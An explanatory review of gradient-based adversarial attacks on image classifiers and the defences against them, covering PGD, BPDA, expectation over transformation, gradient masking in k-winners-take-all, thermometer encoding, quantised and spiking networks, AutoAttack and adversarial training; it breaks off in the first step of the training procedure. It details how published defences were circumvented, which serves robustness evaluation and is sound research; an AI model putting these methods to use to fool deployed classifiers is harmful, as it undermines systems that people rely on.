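# Deterministic defences against gradient-based adversarial attacks, compared with randomised and input-transformation defences

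## What is a gradient-based attack, and when is a defence against it deterministic?

A gradient-based adversarial attack uses a neural network's own derivatives to make it err. The usual target is an image classifier, a program that takes in a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each of several classes, such as "cat" or "truck". The class with the highest score is its answer. Training sets the network's internal weights by computing how the loss, a measure of error, changes as each weight changes. An attacker who has the weights can instead compute how the loss changes as each pixel changes, then nudge every pixel in the direction that increases the loss. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier now gives a wrong answer.

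Some defences against such attacks change only the training and leave an ordinary network that classifies each picture in one fixed computation. Others add random noise, compress or redraw the picture, or search for a cleaner version of it before classifying it. These defences are hard to compare because a defence can defeat an attack without making the classifier more robust. Removing the harmful changes makes it more robust, but leaving them in place and spoiling the derivatives that the attacker uses to find them does not.

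An adversarial example is an input that the model misclassifies even though it differs from a correctly classified input by no more than a stated limit. For an image x with true class y and a classifier f, a change δ succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker alter every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can change some pixels more by changing others less. Most of the evidence concerns CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

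Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Real attackers need not keep their changes within a norm bound, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the norm-bounded setting a highly limited picture of actual threats. They argue that it is still worth studying because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too.

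### How the attack works

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only a linear model to explain why changes too small to see can affect a model's output. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds the results to get the score w·x. If the attacker adds η to the image, the score changes by w·η. If each entry of η must lie between −ε and ε, the attacker increases the score most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The score then rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight.

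A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, changing a single value by ε moves the score by only about 0.0003 on average. An attacker who changes every value by ε, with each change pushing the score the same way, can move it by 0.01 × 3,072 × 8/255, or about 0.96.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the shifts mostly cancel. With every weight at 0.01 in size, the typical net movement is about 0.017, some 55 times less than the attacker gets. Training on noise therefore gives weak protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed images of handwritten digits, the networks still misclassified at least 86% of adversarial examples.

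Deep networks are nonlinear but behave approximately linearly over short distances. The gradient ∇ₓL, which lists how fast the loss L rises as each input value rises, can therefore be used in place of a linear model's weights. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε along the sign of this gradient. With a large ε of 0.25, it produced an error rate of 89.4% on an undefended digit classifier.

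A single step is crude, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. In the ℓ∞ form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps. The loss L is usually cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the true class y a low probability. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each derivative, so every value moves by the same step α. The projection Π then enforces the budget by moving any value more than ε from the original image back to that limit, and it keeps the result a valid image. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient scaled to unit length, and the projection shrinks the whole change until its length is at most ε.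 The name includes "descent" because it comes from the textbook algorithm for minimising a function, although the attacker increases the loss.

PGD might get stuck on a poor local maximum. To see how often it does, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of two datasets and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image. The runs ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They also acknowledged that such a search might miss isolated higher maxima. Their experiments covered ordinary and adversarially trained networks (networks that learn from adversarial examples generated during training), but not the defences built later, many of which altered the gradient.

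### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of images for which no perturbation within the budget fools the model. Even if the attacker may use only whole steps of an 8-bit image, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 settings, which gives up to 17 to the power of 3,072 combinations, too many to try. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) notes that the exact calculation is intractable in general, and that for norm-bounded changes it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks.

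Evaluators therefore search for adversarial examples. Finding one proves that the model can be fooled on that image, since anyone can check the example, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Suppose a model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly and an attack fools it on 4,000 of those. Its robust accuracy is then at most 50%, and a better attack can only lower that upper bound. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer on a given image. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, often well below the upper bound found by attacks.

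The reliability of a robust accuracy figure depends on how much effort went into lowering it, and a published figure can greatly overstate a defence's robustness. One defence for handwritten digits had a published robust accuracy of 64.25%, which fell to 0% when Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked it again at the same budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still warns that such figures depend heavily on how an evaluator configures and implements the attack.

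### What a defence needs at test time

This work usually assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights and the whole defence, and normally lacks only the outcomes of random draws that the defence has yet to make. Carlini and colleagues justify this exception by analogy with encryption keys. They consider a secret acceptable if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each query meets both conditions, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

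Whether a defence is deterministic depends on what it does at test time. Nearly all training involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the data, but the trained network gives the same scores for the same picture every time. At test time, a defence may need random draws, an auxiliary network or preprocessing step, an optimisation loop, or only one forward pass (one run of the input through the network's layers). Some defences examined in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) need more than one of the first three.

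| Defence | Random draws | Extra network or preprocessing | Search or optimisation loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | no | no | no |
| JPEG compression before classifying | no | yes | no |
| Stochastic activation pruning (switches off random neurons) | yes | no | no |
| Random resizing and padding of the image | yes | yes | no |
| PixelDefend (searches for a more probable image nearby, using a generative model) | no | yes | yes |

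JPEG compression turns the same picture into the same compressed picture every time, so a classifier that compresses its input first is deterministic. People often group it with random input transformations, which can cause confusion. Such a classifier is also a static defence, meaning that it uses neither random draws nor optimisation at test time, although it includes a step that an ordinary network lacks. PixelDefend is deterministic but not static, because it runs a greedy search at test time. A random defence can also become deterministic if its owner reuses the same draws for every query. Comparing this fixed-seed version with the original can help show how much of the defence's robustness comes from the randomness and how much from the transformation itself.

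### When the gradient misleads

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not help an attacker find adversarial examples, even though such examples still exist near the input. Athalye and colleagues call the masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from a defence's design, and they distinguish three kinds, each with its own workaround for the attacker.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because some operation has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. Take a defence that rounds each pixel value to one of eight levels. Moving a value slightly usually leaves the rounded value where it was, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere, with a sudden jump at each threshold. PGD receives a gradient of zeros and stays put. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let g be the preprocessing step and f the classifier behind it, so that the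 defended system computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule its gradient contains the derivative of g, which is the useless part. But a preprocessing step that keeps the picture recognisable has g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of x is 1. The attacker therefore runs the real g forwards and treats it as the identity backwards:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

More generally, the backward pass can replace a layer that has no useful gradient with any smooth function that approximates it. Each step is then slightly inaccurate, and the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the original layer. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in the forward pass too, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

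Stochastic gradients come from random defences. A gradient computed under one random draw tells the attacker how to fool the classifier under that draw, and the next query will use a different one. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the draws out. If the defence applies a random transformation t before classifying, the attacker works on the expected output and estimates its gradient from n samples:

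∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) originally developed the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make physical objects that would fool a classifier from any angle. They drew new viewpoints, lighting and camera noise at every gradient step, and their 3D-printed turtle was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Against a random defence, the attacker samples from the defender's own distribution, which a white-box attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues point out that this can work even when the number of possible draws is very large, because an image that fools the classifier over a moderate sample of draws will often fool it on a new one.

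Vanishing and exploding gradients afflict defences that run a loop. The derivative of a hundred steps in sequence is a product of a hundred derivatives. If each shrinks the signal by a tenth, less than 0.003% of it survives; if each enlarges it by a tenth, it grows nearly 14,000-fold. Neither is much use for choosing a direction. Reparameterisation avoids differentiating through the loop. Suppose that g is a cleaning loop that moves any image onto some set of "natural" images, and that the attacker can find a differentiable function h whose outputs already belong to that set, so that

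g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The attacker then writes the image as x = h(z) and searches over z. Cleaning leaves such images unchanged, so the attacker needs only the gradient of f(h(z)). If the defence cleans images by projecting them onto the outputs of an image generator, that generator can serve as h. However, cleaning must leave h(z) unchanged in practice, and an iterative projection that stops before it is exact will alter even the generator's own outputs.

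Athalye and colleagues tested their new attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine defences claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks circumvented six of these completely and one partly.

### Warning signs

Masking often arises by accident, so evaluators need ways to detect it. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms. In each, an attack with more information or freedom does no better than a restricted one, which should not happen if the stronger attack is working.

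- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack, which sees only the model's outputs, beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker could have run the same attack and has the gradients as well.
- An attack with no budget limit fails to reach 100% success. It could simply replace the picture with one of another class.
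- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, turns up adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not bring more success, although every change allowed under the smaller budget remains allowed.

Carlini and colleagues add further checks. Doubling the number of steps should not improve an attack that has converged. No model can beat random guessing at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, because that is enough to turn any image solid grey. For a randomised defence, they advise fixing the random draws and attacking again. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is probably at fault, and the failure should not yet be credited to the randomness. They also stress that passing every test does not prove a defence works, since useless defences can pass them all.

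Recent papers still report these symptoms. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image with a neural network and reconstruct it before classification. One of them, Hyperprior, resisted attacks using gradients taken through the defence well, but failed against black-box attacks and BPDA. The symptoms can also appear in networks without a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) trained ordinary networks to read marks on ballots and found that some had gradients of exactly zero. These networks were so confident that the limited precision of floating-point arithmetic rounded their probabilities to 1 and 0. On a different network, attack success did not rise steadily with the budget.

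### AutoAttack and the models it suits

That numerical failure occurs because every term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss has a factor of either one minus the probability of the true class or the probability of a wrong class. Once the computer rounds the first probability to 1 and the rest to 0, the whole gradient becomes zero. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant causes this without changing any of its predictions. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, partly to deal with this problem. It counts the model as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

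Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent updates raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and then resumes from the best point so far. One version climbs the cross-entropy loss. The other climbs the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that rescaling cannot flatten. With the class scores sorted as z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₃ and so on, its value for a correctly classified image is

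DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change the DLR loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn. The choice of loss can greatly affect the result. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 79.67% with cross-entropy and 41.16% with the targeted DLR loss.

Of the remaining two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to another class, again with nine targets, instead of the highest loss within a budget. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues designed, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps the changes that help, judging only by the class probabilities that the model returns, for 5,000 queries. It is partly a diagnostic tool, since a model on which it beats the other three attacks is probably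 masking its gradients.

Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. For all but one model, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, their figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original paper had used an attack that needed far more computation. Each attack in the set was unreliable by itself. Compared with the best attack on the same model, the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD overestimated robust accuracy by up to 89 points, Square Attack by up to 70, FAB by up to 59, and the DLR version of Auto-PGD by almost 12.

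Randomised models need a modified procedure. Croce and Hein used EOT, averaging 20 gradients at each step, and left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw can make them fail. Square Attack is also a less reliable check here, because black-box attacks can do poorly against randomised ensembles whose members mask their gradients, according to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024).

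These limits shaped RobustBench, the public leaderboard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms that AutoAttack is still the standard tool for it. RobustBench admits only models that generally have non-zero gradients, a fully deterministic forward pass and no optimisation loop within that pass. Croce and colleagues give a reason for each rule. Zero gradients force the evaluator to use weaker gradient-free attacks, or BPDA with a stand-in chosen for each defence. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and EOT does not always solve this. A model whose output can vary for the same input also has no robust accuracy in the ordinary sense. Differentiating through an optimisation loop takes a lot of computation or is impractical, and attacking such a model usually requires hand-made losses.

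The organisers concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and they promise to relax them if a reliable standard test appears for the excluded kinds of defence. They also note that randomness can improve robustness and yield certificates. Comparing defences is still difficult, because the robust accuracies of ordinary fixed networks come from one common test, while those of random and optimising defences come from purpose-built attacks of varying quality.

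In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they tested from leading conferences. Nearly all of these defences had already faced adaptive attacks by the researchers who proposed them. The new attacks used known techniques, so the earlier evaluations had mainly lacked skill in applying them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. RobustBench's three conditions for admitting a defence do not remove the need for such attacks, because k-winners-take-all, a deterministic defence designed to mask gradients, satisfies all three.

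## Can a network be protected by making its gradients useless?

The simplest way to resist a gradient-based attack is to change one small component of a network, such as its activation function or its encoding of pixels, so that the derivatives no longer help the attacker. The network remains static and runs almost as fast as before. Most defences of this kind masked their gradients unintentionally, but k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) was designed to do so, which makes it the most direct test of the idea.

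### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, started from research suggesting that accurate classifiers always have adversarial examples. They asked whether a network could make these examples "evasive rather than eliminated". Their design replaces the activation function, the simple nonlinear operation that follows each layer. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest. k-WTA takes the whole output y of a layer and keeps only its k largest values:

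φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

Layers differ in size, so the designer chooses a sparsity ratio γ, and a layer with N outputs keeps the k = ⌊γN⌋ largest. Finding these values takes time proportional to N, as applying ReLU does, and the rest of the network doesn't have to change.

Suppose a layer has five outputs, (2.0, 0.5, 1.31, 1.30, −0.7), and k = 2. The activation returns (2.0, 0, 1.31, 0, 0). If the fourth value rises by 0.02, to 1.32, it overtakes the third, and the activation returns (2.0, 0, 0, 1.32, 0). For a neuron in the next layer with weights (1, 1, 1, −1, 1), this lowers the input from 3.31 to 0.68. With ReLU, the same change would have lowered it only from 2.51 to 2.49.

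An attacker cannot predict this drop from the gradient. Before the swap, the fourth value is switched off, so the derivative with respect to it is exactly zero, and an attacker who relies on derivatives has no reason to change it. The jump is larger when γ is small, because the two values that swap are then larger.

One such jump would barely hinder PGD, but k-WTA networks have a great many. Xiao and colleagues proved a result for a layer with random initial weights, l outputs and an input x of m values. If l is at least of the order of (m/γβ)·log(m/γβ), then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ the set of winners changes for any input whose squared distance from x, measured perpendicular to x, is at least β‖x‖². (Distance along x doesn't count, because scaling the input doesn't change the ranking of the outputs.) Wider layers satisfy the condition for smaller β, so in a wide network even a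 tiny step changes the winners. The linear pieces of a k-WTA network don't join at their edges, unlike those of a ReLU network.

Training still works because it uses derivatives with respect to the weights, and the jumps are sparse in the much larger space of weights. It slows down when γ is 0.2 or less, so Xiao and colleagues started with a larger γ and lowered it in small steps. They also argued that BPDA, which uses a smooth approximation in the backward pass, would fail here because the attacker would need an approximation at every layer and the errors would accumulate.

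### How averaging defeats it

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released k-WTA networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They chose γ = 0.1, the setting with the best published results. The claimed robust accuracy was 13.1% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. The original tests used 20 to 40 attack steps without restarts. With 400 steps of PGD, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

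A plot of the model's scores along a random direction showed why. The scores stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, and then did the same again, all within a 0.1% change to the input. A gradient describes only the small plateau where it is computed, so it doesn't show how the scores change over larger distances.

The remedy is to measure the slope over a wider area. At each of 100 steps, Tramèr and colleagues estimated an average gradient using 20,000 random perturbations of the current image, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 8/255. Their printed formula averages exact gradients at those points, but their text describes a black-box attack based on finite differences (differences in the loss between nearby points), which would also register the jumps themselves. The attack reduced robust accuracy to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially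 trained one.

The attack needs about two million evaluations of the network per image, so k-WTA does make the attacker work harder. Athalye and colleagues argue, however, that a defence is not more robust merely because it takes ten times longer to attack.

Adversarial training without k-WTA does far better than 0.16%. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for it at nearly the same perturbation budget. With k-WTA, PGD rarely finds the strong adversarial examples, during training as well as during an attack, so the network trains on weak examples and never learns to resist stronger ones.

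Xiao and colleagues had also tried transfer attacks, which craft adversarial examples on a separately trained copy and then use them on the target. Tramèr and colleagues consider these a poor test because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally. The best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they cannot disprove a claimed robust accuracy below roughly 50%.

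### Searching a few dimensions exhaustively

The averaging attack shows that adversarial examples exist near k-WTA's inputs. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to measure how well the defence hides them. Searching all 3,072 dimensions around a CIFAR-10 image is infeasible, so the method, called a subspace grid-sweep, searches only a few. It chooses one to six perpendicular directions, lays an evenly spaced grid over the part of that subspace within the perturbation budget, and classifies every grid point. The grid has 1,001 points for one direction, and nine positions along each direction for six, or up to 531,441 points in all.

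They then searched the same slice by random sampling, with as many points as the grid, and by PGD. The budget was an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. If PGD fails on images where the grid search succeeds, the gradients it follows are probably misleading. The test suits deterministic defences, because each grid point has a single fixed answer. Each figure below is a share of the images on which at least one of the methods fooled the network.

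| Search method | Undefended network | k-WTA network |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-sweep | 98% | 95% |
| Random sampling | 99% | 88% |
| PGD, one run | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 10 restarts | 100% | 86% |
| PGD, 20 restarts | 100% | 91% |

PGD with 10 restarts found every vulnerable image on the undefended network. On the k-WTA network, a single PGD run missed more than a third of the vulnerable images, and blind sampling found far more. Adding restarts recovered many of the missed images, probably because starting from many random points amounts to a random search. Restarts helped less in larger subspaces. With six directions, 20 restarts found 83% of the vulnerable images, while the grid found all of them.

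Lucas and colleagues concluded that k-WTA does not make adversarial examples rarer. The table alone can't establish this, because each column is relative to its own network's total, so a network with very few vulnerable images could produce the same percentages. The fall to 0% under the averaging attack is better evidence.

### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding changes the input instead of the activation. It replaces each pixel value x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a row of l bits:

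τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues designed it to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The encoding absorbs some changes. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.031, a value of 0.66 stays between 0.6 and 0.7, so its code stays the same. But a value of 0.69 can reach 0.72, which turns on a seventh bit. If pixel values were spread evenly, the attacker could flip a bit in a little over half of them.

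Buckman and colleagues could not run ordinary PGD on bits, so they wrote their own attack for the encoded input. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, they reported a robust accuracy of 50% for the encoding alone and 80% when they added adversarial training with that attack. Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced the 80% to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attack without access to the defence did better than one with full access.

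Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, replacing each jump with a ramp so that every threshold below the pixel's value contributed a usable derivative. Accuracy with the encoding alone fell to 1% at half the budget and to 0% at the full budget, no better than an undefended network. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. This was again below adversarial training without the encoding because, as with k-WTA, the training had used a weak attack.

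### Masking by arithmetic

Some defences without jumps mask their gradients through the limits of computer arithmetic. Defensive distillation, proposed by Papernot and colleagues in 2016, trains a network to reproduce the class probabilities of an earlier one. During training, it divides the scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. At test time it drops the division, which leaves the scores very large. If the top score leads by 200, a wrong class gets a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, as it did in the ballot-reading networks. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence in the same year, and Tramèr and colleagues describe a simple way to break it by dividing the scores by a large constant before computing the gradient.

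That remedy doesn't always work on similar defences. Pang and colleagues trained a network to place each image's features near a fixed target vector for its class, and the scores again had gaps of about 200. When Tramèr and colleagues divided the scores by a constant, accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. They then discarded the cross-entropy loss and moved each image's features towards the target vector of a wrong class, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at ε = 0.031.

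A layer that leaves its input mathematically unchanged can still break the gradient. For example, log(exp(y)) equals y for every y, but in 32-bit arithmetic exp(−110) rounds to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The chain rule gives the derivative as exp(y) × 1/exp(y), which should be 1 but becomes zero times infinity at y = −110. Verma and Swami's defence had a chain of operations with this effect. It combined many small classifiers, each trained to output one bit of a code for the class, and its implementation applied logarithms and exponentials in turn to merge their outputs.

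They claimed 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. They also reported nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image plain grey. They cited the fall in accuracy as ε grew as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable operations and switched to a loss computed on the raw scores, which brought accuracy below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts per class, brought it below 5%.

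### Quantised networks

Rounding also occurs in networks whose owners only want to save memory or power. A quantised network stores its weights, its activations or both in a few bits instead of the usual 32. Rounding shatters the gradient, and *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that this can make a network look resistant even though an attacker can bypass the rounding with a smooth full-precision copy. Some researchers have used low precision as a defence. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, including EMPIR, which takes a majority vote between one full-precision network and two low-precision ones.

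*AERIAL* (2026) contains an unusually clean check for gradient masking in 8-bit networks that classify recordings of brain activity. One version was rounded after training, and the other was trained with simulated rounding. At a perturbation budget of 0.005, direct attacks left robust accuracies of 22.57% and 22.52% respectively. Adversarial examples made on the full-precision network left 22.78% and 22.70%. If rounding had spoiled the gradients, these examples should have done clearly more damage than the direct attacks, but they did very slightly less. The gradients of the version trained with rounding also pointed in almost the same direction as those of the full-precision network, with a cosine similarity of 0.998.

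Eight-bit rounding therefore neither seriously masked the gradients nor protected the network, since the full-precision network on its own kept 22.83% accuracy under direct attack. Eight bits allow 256 levels, so the result may not extend to much coarser rounding.

*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) tests coarser rounding. A weightless network turns its input into bits and looks the patterns up in tables, so it has no gradient to follow. The researchers instead attacked an ordinary network and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the weightless one. An iterative attack fooled the ordinary network on about 94% of the images. Only 8.69% of those adversarial examples also fooled the weightless network when it used one bit per input value, compared with 35.66% when it used six.

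These numbers could mean that one-bit encoding discards most small changes, or that the ordinary network is a worse stand-in for the one-bit version. The paper cautions that non-smooth preprocessing can make a network appear robust when the attack is not adaptive. Because transfer attacks are usually weak, the 8.69% is not evidence that the remaining images are safe.

### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks imitate the brief pulses of biological neurons to save energy. Each neuron accumulates input in a "membrane potential" V over several time steps. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a 1 and resets; otherwise it emits a 0. The output is a step function of V, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined.

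To train such a network, researchers use BPDA under another name: in the backward pass, a smooth bump called a surrogate gradient replaces the step's derivative. One common surrogate is

g(x) = α / (2·[1 + (παx/2)²]), with x = V − threshold

The constant α sets the surrogate's sharpness. With α = 2, a neuron at a distance of 1 from the threshold passes back a gradient of 0.092. With α = 10, it passes back only 0.020. A sharper surrogate is closer to the true step and so distorts the gradient less, but it leaves most neurons with almost no gradient to pass back. An attacker must make the same choice, and *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a deployed network doesn't reveal which surrogate was used in training. Even if the attacker knows it, a surrogate that works well for training may not work well for an attack.

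*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of surrogate matters. Its attack gives every neuron its own α, inversely proportional to a running average of that neuron's distance from its threshold, so neurons that stay near the threshold get sharper surrogates than those that stay far from it. The attack also uses an optimiser that tolerates inaccurate gradients.

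Auto-PGD, using the surrogate gradient from training, fooled an adversarially trained spiking network on 75.38% of CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255. The new attack fooled it on 88.44%. If these rates cover only images that the network originally classified correctly, as is usual, its robust accuracy was about 19% under Auto-PGD and about 9% under the new attack.

The gap was wider for a newer type of neuron that has no fixed threshold or reset. The attack using the training surrogate succeeded 78.49% of the time, and the new attack 98.56%. HART, an earlier attack built for spiking networks, succeeded 44.71% of the time. Testing only with HART would have put the network's robust accuracy at about 43%, when the true figure was about 1% at most.

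Earlier attacks may have seemed better than they were because their inventors compared them over only 10 steps. With 100 steps, Wang and colleagues found that the method from *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack* did worse than the plain training surrogate on the same CIFAR-10 network. Even their own attack was still gaining slightly after 1,000 steps, so their figures are upper bounds on robustness. They also point out that adversarial training for spiking networks typically uses 5 to 10 PGD steps with the training surrogate, so these networks have the same weakness as adversarially trained k-WTA.

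Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) made a more careful check in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*. They converted an adversarially trained ordinary network into a spiking one and attacked it using surrogate gradients of several shapes and widths. They counted an attack on an image as successful if any surrogate worked. They also ran the Square Attack, which uses no gradients and works the same way on both kinds of network. Both networks had 90% of their weights pruned. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255.

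| Attack | Spiking network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 92.3% |
| PGD | 26.1% | 22.2% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21.1% | 19.3% |
| Square Attack, 500 queries | 52.3% | 61.1% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 36.3% | 32.7% |

The gradient-based attacks beat Square Attack on both networks, which is evidence against severe gradient masking. The spiking network also did slightly better than the ordinary one under three of the four attacks. But its lead under Auto-PGD is only 1.8 points, and a later attack by Wang and colleagues gained far more than that on other spiking networks. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, the ordinary network did better. At 4/255, the unpruned ordinary network kept 23.5% accuracy under PGD, while its spiking version kept 8.9%. An attack designed for spiking networks had left the spiking version with 16.4%, so here too a single surrogate method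 overstated the defence's robustness.

One recent result looks like gradient masking but may not be. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked a spiking object detector, which draws labelled boxes around things in a photograph. Ten steps of PGD cut its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.528 to 0.042. A stronger attack, Auto-PGD with 100 steps, left it slightly higher, at 0.056. But both attacks were minimising the detector's total confidence, not its precision. By removing 89.0% of detections, compared with 29.0% for the weaker attack, Auto-PGD was more effective at its intended task. Kang and Baek also found that attacks transferred from other models had almost no effect, the opposite of what masking usually produces. An evaluator should therefore check for masking using the quantity that the attack optimises.

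### What would show that the adversarial examples are gone

A gradient-based attack can fail because the network is robust or because its gradients are masked, so telling these apart requires attacks that still work when the network's own gradients are useless. The most convincing method is to attack a nearly identical copy that lacks the suspect component. Removing the logarithms and exponentials from Verma and Swami's defence produced such a copy, and the full-precision network in *AERIAL* is another. If attacks on the copy also fail, and the copy behaves almost exactly like the original, masking is an unlikely explanation. No copy that close is known for k-WTA, so the evaluator has to average over a neighbourhood of the input, or run attacks that use only the network's scores or labels until those attacks stop improving.

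A grid sweep can help evaluate the defence if the evaluator reports absolute counts of vulnerable images. PGD should find nearly all the vulnerable images that the grid sweep finds, and both should find fewer than they do on the same network without the component. The first result alone would show only that the gradients reliably guide attacks, which is also true of an undefended network.

A defence can also be tested by combining it with adversarial training. If a component removes adversarial examples, an adversarially trained network that includes it should be at least as robust to a strong adaptive attack as the same network trained without the component. k-WTA and thermometer encoding both failed this test badly. Tramèr and colleagues accept that some versions of the ideas they broke might still improve robustness, but they say that anyone who claims this must support it with a strong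 adaptive evaluation.

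## How robust does adversarial training make an ordinary network?

Adversarial training changes only the images that a network learns from, replacing each one with an adversarial example made against the network in its current state. In the 2018 tests by Athalye and colleagues, the two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at close to the usual budget of 8/255. The other version, which reused attacks made on an earlier network, kept 15% at about half that budget.

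### The training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done its worst to each image:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum has no formula, so PGD stands in for it. (Certified training puts a provable upper bound on the loss there instead.) One step of training runs in this order:

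1. Take a batch of images, move each to a random point within the budget, and run PGD on it with the weights frozen.
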